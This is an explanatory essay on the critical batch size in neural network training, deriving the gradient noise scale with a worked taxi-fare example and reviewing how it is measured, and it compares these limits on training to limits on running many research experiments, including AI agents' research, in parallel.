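# Critical batch size in neural network training as an analogy for limits on parallel research

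## Batches, steps and rounds of research

The critical batch size is roughly the number of training examples a neural network can process at once before adding more stops making training faster. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed a simple theory of where that limit lies and tested it on tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Running many experiments at once in a laboratory seems similar. If the analogy holds, a laboratory that keeps adding experiments, and people or AI systems to run them, will also reach a point where adding more saves very little time.

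### One step of training, by hand

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A made-up case with a single weight has all the parts that matter here.

Suppose a model predicts taxi fares. Its only weight, w, is a price in euros per kilometre and starts at 1, so the model's first guess for a two-kilometre trip is 2 euros. The loss measures how wrong a guess is, here as the squared difference between the guess and the real fare. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how steeply and in which direction the loss changes as w increases. For one trip, it equals the guess minus the fare, multiplied by twice the distance. If the gradient is negative, raising w slightly would lower the loss.

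| Trip | Real fare | Loss at w = 1 | Gradient at w = 1 | Gradient at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 km | 8 | 36 | −24 | −16 |
| 2 km | 4 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 1 km | 4 | 9 | −6 | −4 |
| Average | | 12.5 | −10 | −5 |

These four trips are a batch, and the batch size is four. Training averages their gradients, which gives −10, and moves the weight in the opposite direction by a fraction of that average. This fraction is called the step size or learning rate. If it is 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2. Each such update is a step. At w = 2 the average gradient is −5, so the next step moves w to 2.5. The one after that moves it to 2.75, and w gradually approaches 3, the best single price per kilometre for these four trips. The loss at w = 3 is still 2.5, because no single price fits all four.

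Each gradient in the w = 1 column depends only on one trip and the current weight, so four machines could compute one each at the same time and pool the results. Engineers call this kind of parallel work data parallelism. Nobody can start on the w = 2 column until the first step has set the new weight, and extra machines would not make that happen sooner. Steps are serial work because each one starts from the weight set by the one before.

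Extra examples do help within a step, because a single example is a poor guide. Taken alone, the four taxi trips would have moved the weight to 1.2, 3.4, 1.8 and 1.6. An average over more trips scatters less, but the benefit eventually runs out. According to McCandlish and colleagues, the update from a very small batch is mostly noise, and several small updates in a row achieve little more than one update on all their examples together. With a very large batch, two random batches have almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation for almost no gain. For example, if a million taxi trips also average −10, the weight still goes to 2.

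In the taxi example, a longer step can replace several short ones: a step size of 0.2 lands on 3 at once. A step size above 0.4 would leave the model worse off than it started. McCandlish and colleagues derive the general version of this limit, in which a step more than twice the best length can raise the loss. A single step is enough in the example because there is only one weight and the loss is very simple. A real network has up to trillions of weights, and the slope changes quickly along some directions and slowly along others, so a step short enough to be safe in the first kind of direction is too short for the second. Even a perfect gradient describes the slope only at the model's current weights, so training has to measure it again after each step.

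In practice, this means trading training time against total compute. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the two extremes. When batches are very small, doubling the batch size halves the training time without using more compute, since twice as many chips run for half as long. When batches are very large, adding chips does not make training faster. The critical batch size lies between these extremes, where training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

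### Research in rounds

Research has a similar structure. A team chooses some experiments, runs them at the same time, shares the results and uses them to choose the next set. Each cycle is a round. More people and machines can run more experiments in parallel within a round, but the next round has to wait until the results are in and somebody has made sense of them.

A team could run 1,000 experiments in a single round or in ten rounds of 100. If every experiment takes a week, the single round takes one week and the ten rounds take ten, but the extra nine weeks let the team use earlier results to choose later experiments. In the single round, the team chooses every experiment before seeing any results. With ten rounds, it chooses the second hundred after seeing 100 results and the last hundred after seeing 900. On average, it has seen 450 results when it chooses an experiment.

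That knowledge can be nearly useless or very valuable, depending on the problem. Two hypothetical cases show the extremes.

Suppose the team wants to find the best value of one setting between 0 and 1. The measurements have no noise, and results get steadily worse on either side of the best value. One round of 1,000 evenly spaced tests narrows the best value to an interval about 0.002 wide. If the team instead runs ten rounds of 100 tests, the first round narrows it only to an interval about 0.02 wide, but each later round can put all its tests inside the interval left by the previous one. After ten rounds the interval is about 10⁻¹⁷ wide, which is narrower than a single round of any feasible size could achieve.

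Now suppose the team has 1,000 unrelated chemical compounds and exactly one of them works. The team learns nothing from a failed test about which compound to try next. If it tests them in batches of 100, it can stop when it finds the right one, after 550 tests on average. But that takes 5.5 rounds on average, instead of a single round of 1,000. A team that is in a hurry and has enough test tubes should test them all at once.

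Most research presumably lies between these. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the example of a team trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, build and test each improvement, and a better factory probably takes several rounds of this. Some later experiments cannot be described at the start because they are repairs to faults that only earlier experiments reveal.

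Even with enormous computing power, a research team could not avoid working in rounds by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the winner, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell works out what this would involve for AI research. A model with 10 trillion weights, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Any real round is a tiny sample of what the team could have tried, so what the team knows when it chooses that sample matters a great deal.

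### Why the question has become practical

For most of the history of science, the number of researchers grew slowly, and a laboratory rarely had to consider what it would do with a hundred times as many. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments, change that. A company can start another copy of an agent as soon as it has the chips to run it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported the same number for Reuters. Anthropic itself released the figure that September. It covers one platform and counts agents rather than experiments, so it includes agents that review code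 or tidy data.

The length of an experiment has not changed in a comparable way. In AI research, an experiment is often a training run, a long chain of steps that must be done in order. More chips let a laboratory run more of these chains side by side, as Trammell points out, but shortening each chain takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The training result applies literally here, since a laboratory can shorten a training run by using larger batches, but only until they near the critical batch size.

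At Anthropic, effort, as measured by internal use of Claude, has grown far more than the speed of development. The value of that use, at the prices the company charges customers, rose more than 250 times between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

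These two numbers alone do not show a limit on parallel research. The 250-fold rise covers use across the whole company, including sales and contracts, and the two comparisons have different starting dates. A shortage of chips for experiments could also produce the same gap. According to thezvi, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, first author of the batch-size paper and now a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the assessment in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

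### The analogy, and what decides it

Processing more examples at once reduces the number of training steps only up to a critical batch size, because beyond that size an extra example hardly changes the average that sets the next step. Running more experiments at once would likewise reduce the number of rounds of research until the team reaches a critical number, N_crit, beyond which an extra result would hardly change what it does next.

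Nobody seems to have published this analogy in full. Trammell comes closest, arguing from growth economics that the tools for dividing and recombining research limit how much of it can usefully be done at once. The comparison with batches is more specific and could fail in more specific ways. Whether it holds for a given kind of research depends on the answers to three questions.

Training averages results, whereas researchers often select among theirs. Every example in a training batch affects the change to the weight, and the odd ones cancel out. Researchers sometimes average too, when they repeat a measurement to get a firmer number, but often they try many things and keep the one that worked. In the taxi example, if the four trips stand for four researchers, they propose weights of 1.2, 3.4, 1.8 and 1.6. Averaging the proposals gives 2, with a loss of 5. Testing each proposal on all four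 trips and keeping the best gives 3.4, the outlier that averaging would dilute, with a loss of only 2.9. Selection requires more testing, here sixteen further guesses checked against real fares, and the test must be able to tell a good proposal from a lucky one. But when a team selects, variation between experiments can help it find a better result, so the reason for a limit in training does not carry over unchanged.

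The benefit of running experiments in parallel depends partly on whether they are independent. Averaging over a larger batch improves reliability at the usual rate only if the examples are independent draws, as McCandlish and colleagues state in a footnote. Four copies of the eight-euro trip would move the weight to 3.4, just as one copy does. Experiments chosen by copies of a single AI model may not be independent, since the copies tend to produce the same ideas and overlook the same possibilities. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He also expects that developers could eventually make a group of AI agents more varied than a human team of the same size, so this limitation may be temporary.

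In the kind of training described above, no machine starts on the next batch until all of them have finished the current one. Few laboratories work like that. An experiment that finishes on Tuesday can shape one that starts on Wednesday, while a third runs until the end of the month. If results flow continuously, the number of rounds stops being a good measure of time. Waits can also get longer as a team grows, because somebody has to read and understand the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck on what the agents produced. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A few thousand more experiment reports could therefore make a round of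 research much longer, whereas averaging a few thousand more gradients adds little to the length of a training step.

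## Why larger batches stop saving steps

A larger batch gives a better estimate of the true gradient, but that gradient still changes as soon as the weights move. McCandlish and colleagues calculated how much one step can lower the loss at each batch size, then added up the steps of a whole run.

From here on, suppose the four trips in the taxi example are the only trips and are equally common. Training draws each batch from them at random with replacement, so a batch can include the same trip more than once. The true gradient is the average over all four trips, which is −10 at w = 1.

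### How noise falls with batch size

At w = 1 the gradients for the single trips are −2, −24, −8 and −6. They differ from the true gradient by 8, −14, 2 and 4. The average of these squared errors, 70, is the variance of a single-trip gradient. When training averages B independent draws, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the variance falls to 70/B. The typical error, the square root of the variance, is about 8.4 for one trip, 4.2 for four and 0.8 for a hundred. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples.

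The gradient of a real network has one entry for each weight. Let G be the true gradient and G_est the estimate from a batch. The covariance matrix Σ describes the noise in the gradient from a single example. Its diagonal entries are the variances for each weight, and its other entries measure how the errors for two weights vary together. When G_est averages B independent examples, its covariance matrix is Σ/B.

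### The best length for one step

The other quantity needed is curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. In the taxi example, the gradient goes from −10 at w = 1 to −5 at w = 2, so the curvature is 5. With many weights, the Hessian matrix H gives how the gradient for each weight changes when any weight changes.

Now move the weights, θ, by a step of size ε against some direction V. As long as the step is short, the new loss is approximately

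L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ε² VᵀHV

GᵀV multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures the gain from going downhill, and is large when V points the same way as the gradient. VᵀHV is the curvature in the direction of travel, and measures the harm from overshooting. That harm grows with the square of ε, so a long enough step always makes things worse.

Training uses the batch estimate G_est as its direction. Averaged over many random batches, the gain is ε|G|², where |G|² is the sum of the squared entries of G. Noise leaves this gain unchanged, because misses in opposite directions cancel. They do not cancel in the overshoot term, which contains the square of the gradient. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

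average of L(θ − εG_est) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) adds up the noise with more weight on directions with high curvature. Only this term depends on the batch size. In the taxi example at w = 1, the average loss after a step is 12.5 − 100ε + 2.5ε²(100 + 70/B).

The best step size is the ε at which this expression is lowest. Setting its derivative to zero gives

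best ε = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ε_max = |G|² / (GᵀHG)

and putting that step size back into the expression gives the improvement in the loss:

best improvement = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴ / (GᵀHG)

Both formulas contain the gradient noise scale in its full form:

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

For the taxi model at w = 1, ε_max is 0.2, the step size that reached the best price in one step. ΔL_max is 10, the drop in loss from 12.5 to 2.5. The noise scale is 350/500, or 0.7. With a batch of one random trip, the best step size is only 0.12, and the loss falls by 5.9 on average. With four random trips it falls by 8.5, and with a hundred it falls by 9.9.

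At a batch size equal to the noise scale, a step makes half as much progress as a step with a perfect gradient. At a tenth of the noise scale, it makes 9 per cent as much, and doubling the batch nearly doubles this to 17 per cent. At ten times the noise scale, it makes 91 per cent as much, and doubling the batch adds only 4 percentage points.

Models simple enough to solve exactly behave in much the same way. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) shows that the largest step size at which the neuron still learns grows in proportion to the batch size at first, then levels off at the limit for a noiseless gradient. Beyond that point, a larger batch gives a better gradient estimate but doesn't allow a larger step. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) similarly finds that the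 number of steps needed to reach a fixed target falls in inverse proportion to the batch size until the step size nears its stability limit.

### The full and the simple noise scale

The full noise scale is expensive to measure because of the Hessian. For a network with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries. McCandlish and colleagues therefore mostly use a simpler version,

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

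B_simple is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Dividing B_simple by the batch size B gives the average squared error of the batch gradient, relative to the squared length of the true gradient. When B equals B_simple, the error is typically as long as the true gradient.

With a single weight, as in the taxi model, the curvature cancels and the two noise scales are the same. They also agree when the curvature is equal in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Otherwise they can differ widely. In a made-up example with two weights, the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the single-example variance is 100 for each. If the gradient is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, B_simple is about 2 and B_noise about 1. If the gradient is 1 for the first and 10 for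 the second, B_simple is still about 2, but B_noise is about 50. The second case could easily arise once training has reduced the gradient in the steep direction, so that most of what remains lies along the shallow one, while noise still moves the weights in the steep direction.

McCandlish and colleagues report that the simple and full versions of the noise scale typically differ only by a small constant factor. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that nobody knows what that factor is for a given model, or whether it is fixed. The objection matters to anyone using the simple noise scale to choose a batch size, and measurements on language models give it some support. The derivation uses only the full version.

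### From one step to a whole run

A step with a batch of B examples makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much progress as a step with a perfect gradient. Matching one perfect step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B steps of B examples each, or B + B_noise examples in total. *Two Clocks* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the same sum for the samples needed per unit of progress.

Suppose that with perfect gradients the whole run would take S_min steps. Adding up the cost of matching each of them gives the total number of steps, S, and the total number of examples, E:

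S = S_min + E_min/B

E = E_min + B × S_min

Here E_min is the sum of the noise scales at all the perfect steps. Very small batches bring E close to E_min, and very large batches bring S close to S_min. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min, which is the average noise scale over the perfect steps.

McCandlish and colleagues write the same relation in a more symmetrical form. Dividing the first equation by S_min gives S/S_min − 1 = B_crit/B, and dividing the second by E_min gives E/E_min − 1 = B/B_crit. Multiplying the two removes the batch size:

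(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

In the other direction, multiplying out the brackets gives SE = S × E_min + E × S_min. Dividing by E and substituting E = BS recovers S = S_min + E_min/B.

That last form is the easiest to use because the number of steps plotted against 1/B is a straight line with slope E_min and vertical intercept S_min. In principle, two runs with different batch sizes are enough to find both.

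As a worked example with invented numbers, take a run with S_min = 10,000 and B_crit = 1,000, so that E_min is 10 million.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples | Steps saved compared with the row above | Extra examples per step saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | | |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 90,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 900 | 1 million |

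If each step takes one second and there are always enough chips, the four runs last about 31 hours, 5.6 hours, 3.1 hours and 2.8 hours. The first tenfold increase in batch size saves about a day and less than doubles the number of examples, while the last saves 15 minutes and uses 900 million more.

Larger batches continue to save steps beyond the critical batch size. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the steps from 20,000 to 15,000 but uses 10 million more examples. The exact point chosen as critical is a convention, and other papers define it differently. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, follows a definition that allows an overhead of only 20 per cent instead of 100. On the curve in the table, that would put the critical batch size at about 200.

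### What sets the bend and what sets the floor

In the worked example, the run needs at least 10,000 steps, however large the batch. This minimum comes from the shape of the loss surface, not from gradient noise, which has almost disappeared at very large batch sizes.

On a noiseless surface with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, a step size above 0.02 would move the weights further away in the steep direction with every step. The best fixed step size is just under that, so each step covers only about 2 per cent of the remaining distance in the shallow direction. Getting a hundred times closer to the best weights takes about 230 steps. With curvatures of 10 and 1 it would take 23, and with equal curvatures a single step would be enough.

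Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied a surface of this kind with noise added. For one direction with curvature h and single-example variance c, the average loss after t steps is

(1 − εh)²ᵗ × starting loss + (1 − (1 − εh)²ᵗ) × εc / (2B(2 − εh))

The first part of the loss is what remains of the starting loss. It shrinks at a rate that depends on the step size and the curvature, but not on the batch size B. The second part comes from noise, which keeps the weights jittering around their best values, and it falls as 1/B. Training with small batches requires short steps to limit this jitter, but when batches are large the jitter hardly matters and the curvature limits the speed of training.

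A change to the training method can save steps at some batch sizes and not at others. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up progress along shallow directions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with real networks, it made no difference at small batch sizes but saved steps at large ones, which raised the critical batch size. Keeping a running average of the weights smooths out jitter. It saved steps at small batch sizes but lost its advantage at large ones, which lowered the critical batch size.

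In the worked example, if a better method cut S_min from 10,000 to 2,500 and left E_min unchanged, training would take 102,500 steps instead of 110,000 with a batch of 100, and 2,600 instead of 10,100 with a batch of 100,000. The critical batch size would rise to 4,000. If a method halved E_min instead, training would take only 60,000 steps with a batch of 100 but still take 10,050 with a batch of 100,000, and the critical batch size would fall to 500. For a fixed training method, noise determines the critical batch size. Lowering S_min also changes it, because B_crit is the ratio of E_min to S_min.

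*Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) proves separate minimums for steps and samples in a model where some groups of weights rarely receive updates. The minimum number of steps follows from a bound on curvature that ignores noise and holds at every batch size. The minimum number of samples depends on the group that receives updates least often.

### Why the best batch grows during training

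As training gets closer to the best weights, the true gradient shrinks towards zero. The single examples go on disagreeing with each other, so their variance need not shrink with it, and the noise scale rises. The taxi model shows this clearly:

| w | True gradient | Variance of one trip's gradient | Noise scale | Share of the best possible progress from four random trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 70 | 0.7 | 85% |
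| 2 | −5 | 43 | 1.7 | 70% |
| 2.5 | −2.5 | 36 | 5.8 | 41% |
| 2.75 | −1.25 | 35 | 22 | 15% |

From the first row to the last, the variance halves, but the squared gradient falls to 1/64 of its first value. At w = 1, the gradients from all four trips point toward a higher price, so any one trip gives the right direction. Near w = 3, some point toward a higher price and others toward a lower one. They mostly cancel, and it takes many trips to estimate the small average that remains.

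OpenAI also suggests that the useful batch size grows as a network learns. An image classifier may first learn edges and textures, which appear in almost every picture, so a few pictures contain most of what it can learn at that stage. Later it learns whole objects such as cats and dogs, and it can use many more pictures at once before they become redundant. For a similar reason, McCandlish and colleagues expect harder tasks to have larger noise scales. They expect the number of weights to matter little, except that larger networks often reach a lower loss, where the noise scale is higher.

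If the noise scale changes during a run, a fixed batch size will sometimes be too large and sometimes too small. Keeping the batch equal to the noise scale throughout also wastes examples. At any moment, enlarging the batch slightly uses B²/B_noise extra examples for each step saved. If this ratio is 10,000 early in the run and 100 later, training should use smaller batches early and larger ones later. Such shifts stop helping only when the ratio is the same throughout the run, so the batch size should grow with the square root of the noise scale.

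Suppose a run would need 10,000 steps with exact gradients, and its noise scale is 100 in the first half and 10,000 in the second. A constant batch of 1,000 needs 60,500 steps and 60.5 million examples. At that batch size, saving one more step takes 10,000 extra examples in the first half but only 100 in the second. Setting the batch equal to the noise scale would reverse the imbalance, requiring 100 extra examples in the first half and 10,000 in the second. With batches of about 182 and then 1,818, saving one more step takes about 331 extra examples in both halves. The run then uses the same 60.5 million examples but needs only 40,250 steps, a third fewer.

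That saving depends on a hundredfold rise halfway through the run. McCandlish and colleagues found a much more gradual rise for a small network that reads house numbers in street photographs, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Their formula then gives a gain of only about 4 per cent. In their experiment, the gain from the schedule was sometimes larger. The schedule also seemed to lower the minimum number of steps, which the theory does not explain. It raised the learning rate along with the batch, and they suggest that starting with a lower rate may have helped.

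### What the derivation assumes

McCandlish and colleagues admit "many unfounded assumptions" in their argument and list most of them. Some of these, if false, would change the result much more than others.

The derivation is based on the step that lowers the loss most immediately, which is often a poor way to plan a whole run. Training that always takes the best immediate step along the true gradient does well for a few steps and then almost stalls. In ordinary runs with a fixed learning rate, McCandlish and colleagues observed that the steps settled at about twice the length that would have been best at that moment. According to the quadratic formula, such a step gains nothing on average, yet the networks kept learning, probably because the weights were swinging back and forth across the steep directions while moving slowly along the shallow ones. The formula is therefore unreliable for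 predicting how much progress a step makes, but it is much better at predicting the relative speed of different batch sizes, which is all the trade-off curve depends on. If noise helps training, for example by shaking the weights out of a poor region, large batches lose that benefit and the critical batch size will be smaller than the formula gives. The argument also covers only the loss on the training data, so it leaves open whether large batches produce models that do worse on new data.

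Uneven curvature, or poor conditioning, causes those swings. It also causes most of the error in the simple noise scale, which can then be too high or too low, as in the example with two weights. Aach and colleagues suggest it as one reason the simple noise scale tends to overestimate the critical batch size for image classification and underestimate it for models that generate text or images.

The quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant along the step. McCandlish and colleagues expect this to matter less, since most steps are short. Where the approximation fails, it should affect large batches most, because they take the longest steps. The minimum number of steps would then differ from the one the formula gives.

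A badly chosen learning rate changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the taxi model has reached w = 2.75 with its step size still at 0.1. With random batches of seven trips or fewer, the next step raises the loss on average. Progress now takes at least eight trips, though at w = 1 a single trip was enough. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found the same thing in language models with up to a billion weights, trained at one constant learning rate for all batch sizes. At first, smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the standard curve predicts. Later in training, larger batches needed less data, and each target loss had a minimum batch size below which training could not reach it. A learning rate that is too low inflates the measured noise scale, because the weights settle closer to the minimum, where the gradient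 is small.

The formulas also assume that training follows the plain gradient, but most language models train with Adam, a method that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the best learning rate grows more slowly with the batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses another training method, the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size to the power 0.56. Quadrupling the batch size therefore raised the best learning rate about 2.2 times, while the formula for small batches gives four times. For Muon, a newer method that transforms the gradient as a whole matrix, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) derives a different expression for the critical batch size. This expression uses the noise after the transformation, divided by the rank of the gradient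 matrix, the number of independent directions in it. Changing the training method can therefore change the noise scale even when the data stay the same.

The 1/B fall in gradient variance also depends on the examples being drawn independently. If training draws a batch without repeats from a finite dataset, the variance falls faster than 1/B and reaches zero once the batch contains every example. Part of the error remains at any batch size if the examples' gradients tend to be off in the same direction.

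Adding up the steps of a run also requires assuming that small and large batches take the model through the same series of states at different speeds. McCandlish and colleagues found some support for this, since well-tuned runs with different batch sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. But *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports an exception for models that generate text by gradually removing noise from it. For each target loss, these models had a minimum batch size as well as a minimum number of steps, even with a well-tuned learning rate. On the 2018 curve, by contrast, even a batch of one would reach the target after roughly E_min steps.

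## Measuring the critical batch size in real training runs

The derivation predicts where larger batches stop being worthwhile, but it rests on so many shaky assumptions that the prediction needs to be checked. Researchers can measure this point in real training by estimating the noise scale from the gradients of a single run, training the same model many times with different batch sizes, or branching short test runs off a longer one. These methods require vastly different amounts of compute. When one team tried both the noise scale and the short test runs on the same language models, the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

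### Reading the noise scale off the gradients

The simple noise scale requires the squared length of the true gradient and the total variance of single-example gradients. Training reveals neither directly, since it only ever produces noisy averages. But noise makes a batch gradient longer on average, and McCandlish and colleagues use the fact that the extra length depends on the batch size:

average of |G_est|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

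Measuring the average squared gradient at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns, the variance and the squared true gradient. In the taxi model at w = 1, the squared gradient averages 170 for single random trips and 117.5 for random batches of four. The difference, 52.5, is three quarters of the variance, so the variance is 70. The squared true gradient is then 170 − 70 = 100, and the noise scale is 70/100 = 0.7, as before.

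When many chips share a batch, training already produces gradients at both batch sizes. Each chip computes a gradient for its own part of the batch, and then the chips average their gradients. The only extra work is recording the gradients' lengths before and after averaging. The measurement needs only one run, which can be unfinished and use small batches.

Individual estimates are erratic, though. Suppose the taxi model has reached w = 2.75, the single trip is the eight-euro one, with a gradient of −10, and the batch of four happens to give the true gradient of −1.25. The equations then give a squared length of about −31 for the true gradient, which is impossible. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average each of the two quantities over many steps before dividing one by the other. Merrill and colleagues compared single documents with batches of 64 and averaged over 4,096 batches for each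 measurement.

Averaging does not remove the error that comes from a badly chosen learning rate. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues changed the learning rate, the batch size or both partway through a run, cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size to a sixteenth of its original value. The measured noise scale rose sixteenfold, even though the model and data were the same, and returned roughly to its old value when they restored the settings.

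This procedure also measures only the simple noise scale. For the network that reads house numbers, McCandlish and colleagues also estimated the full noise scale by taking gradients from batches of several sizes and testing how far the loss could fall along each gradient. This estimate was closer to the critical batch size but took more work.

### Training to a fixed target

The most direct procedure is to choose a target, such as an error rate of 5 per cent, train to it at many batch sizes and count the steps. Fitting the trade-off curve to the counts gives S_min and E_min, and the critical batch size is E_min/S_min. For the house-number network, McCandlish and colleagues set eight targets, from 20 down to 0.4 per cent error. At each batch size, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the run that reached each target first.

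Each batch size needs its own search, because a learning rate that suits small batches can make large ones look useless. The procedure therefore takes a great deal of compute. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models to cover 454 combinations of task, training method and batch size, or about 370 models per combination. That many training runs would be infeasible for a large language model.

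Even with so many runs, it can be hard to tell when a model has reached the target. The loss jumps around from step to step and may cross the target several times. McCandlish and colleagues smooth it first, and they admit that the amount of smoothing, which they chose by hand, noticeably affects the results. Another difficulty is that most training plans lower the learning rate towards the end, so the experimenter has to fix the length of the run before knowing how many steps it will need. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, got around this by keeping the learning rate constant and testing a running average of the weights, which let them stop whenever the model reached the target. (This is a different group from the one that studied momentum on a noisy quadratic surface in 2019.)

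### Branching from a run in progress

Merrill and colleagues looked for a method that would need less compute than full runs and would not rely on the noise scale. They start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and train several branches from it, each with a different batch size. Each branch processes 2 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a branch has k times the original batch size, they multiply its learning rate by the square root of k, a common rule for Adam. The critical batch size at that checkpoint is the largest batch size whose final loss is at most 0.01 above the final loss of every smaller batch size.

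They applied this to two open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have about one billion and seven billion weights. At each of the eight later checkpoints of the smaller model, they tried eight batch sizes. Those 64 branches used 128 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the 4 trillion in the original training run. Branching can also show how the limit changes during a run, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a single limit for training from scratch.

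The procedure assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will stay level afterwards. Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and they note that a longer test might give larger critical batch sizes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that branching also assumes the square-root rule for the learning rate. If the rule is wrong for some model, a large batch could fail the test only because its learning rate was wrong.

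### The measurements of 2018

McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with critical batch sizes from fixed-target runs. Some of their results follow, measured in images for the first five tasks, tokens for the language model and frames for the game.

| Task | Critical batch size at the start | Critical batch size, run average | Simple noise scale, run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
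| House numbers (SVHN) | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding house-number images | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | above 8 million (estimate) | 24 million |

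The last estimate is the batch size the Dota team was using. McCandlish and colleagues took it as a lower bound because the full set of runs would have taken too much compute.

The largest average critical batch size is at least 200,000 times the smallest. The noise scale tracks the critical batch size across that range, but only to an order of magnitude. It is eight times too high for house numbers, ten times too low for one-against-one Dota and twenty times too low for the network that rebuilds images. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for these differences. A team in 2018 could have used the noise scale to learn that training on Dota could use batches thousands of times larger than training on photographs could, but not to choose between 500 and 4,000 house numbers per batch.

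Some of the range comes from the units. A video game frame and a photograph contain different amounts of information, and the text model's 100,000 tokens equal only 5,000 of the 20-token sequences it trained on.

The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times larger than for Atari games, but training a Dota agent did not take vastly more steps. McCandlish and colleagues cautiously suggest that much of the extra computation that more powerful models need may therefore be able to run in parallel. If research is similar, a much harder problem could require far more experiments per round but not many more rounds. However, a comparison between two sets of games is weak evidence even for the claim about training.

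Shallue and colleagues, then at Google, worked at the same time but focused more on describing the limit without prior assumptions than on predicting it. Existing theory gave them little guidance, because the bounds proved for simpler problems ranged from no benefit from larger batches to a fully proportional one. Their experiments covered 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a dataset and a training algorithm, drawn from six families of network, seven datasets and three algorithms. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and learning-rate schedule separately for each batch size, without assuming any rule that linked these settings to the batch size.

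The same pattern appeared in every workload. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. Then each doubling saved less than the one before, until larger batches saved no more steps. The theoretical trade-off curve has much the same shape. The pattern held for different targets, and for error on new data as well as on the training data.

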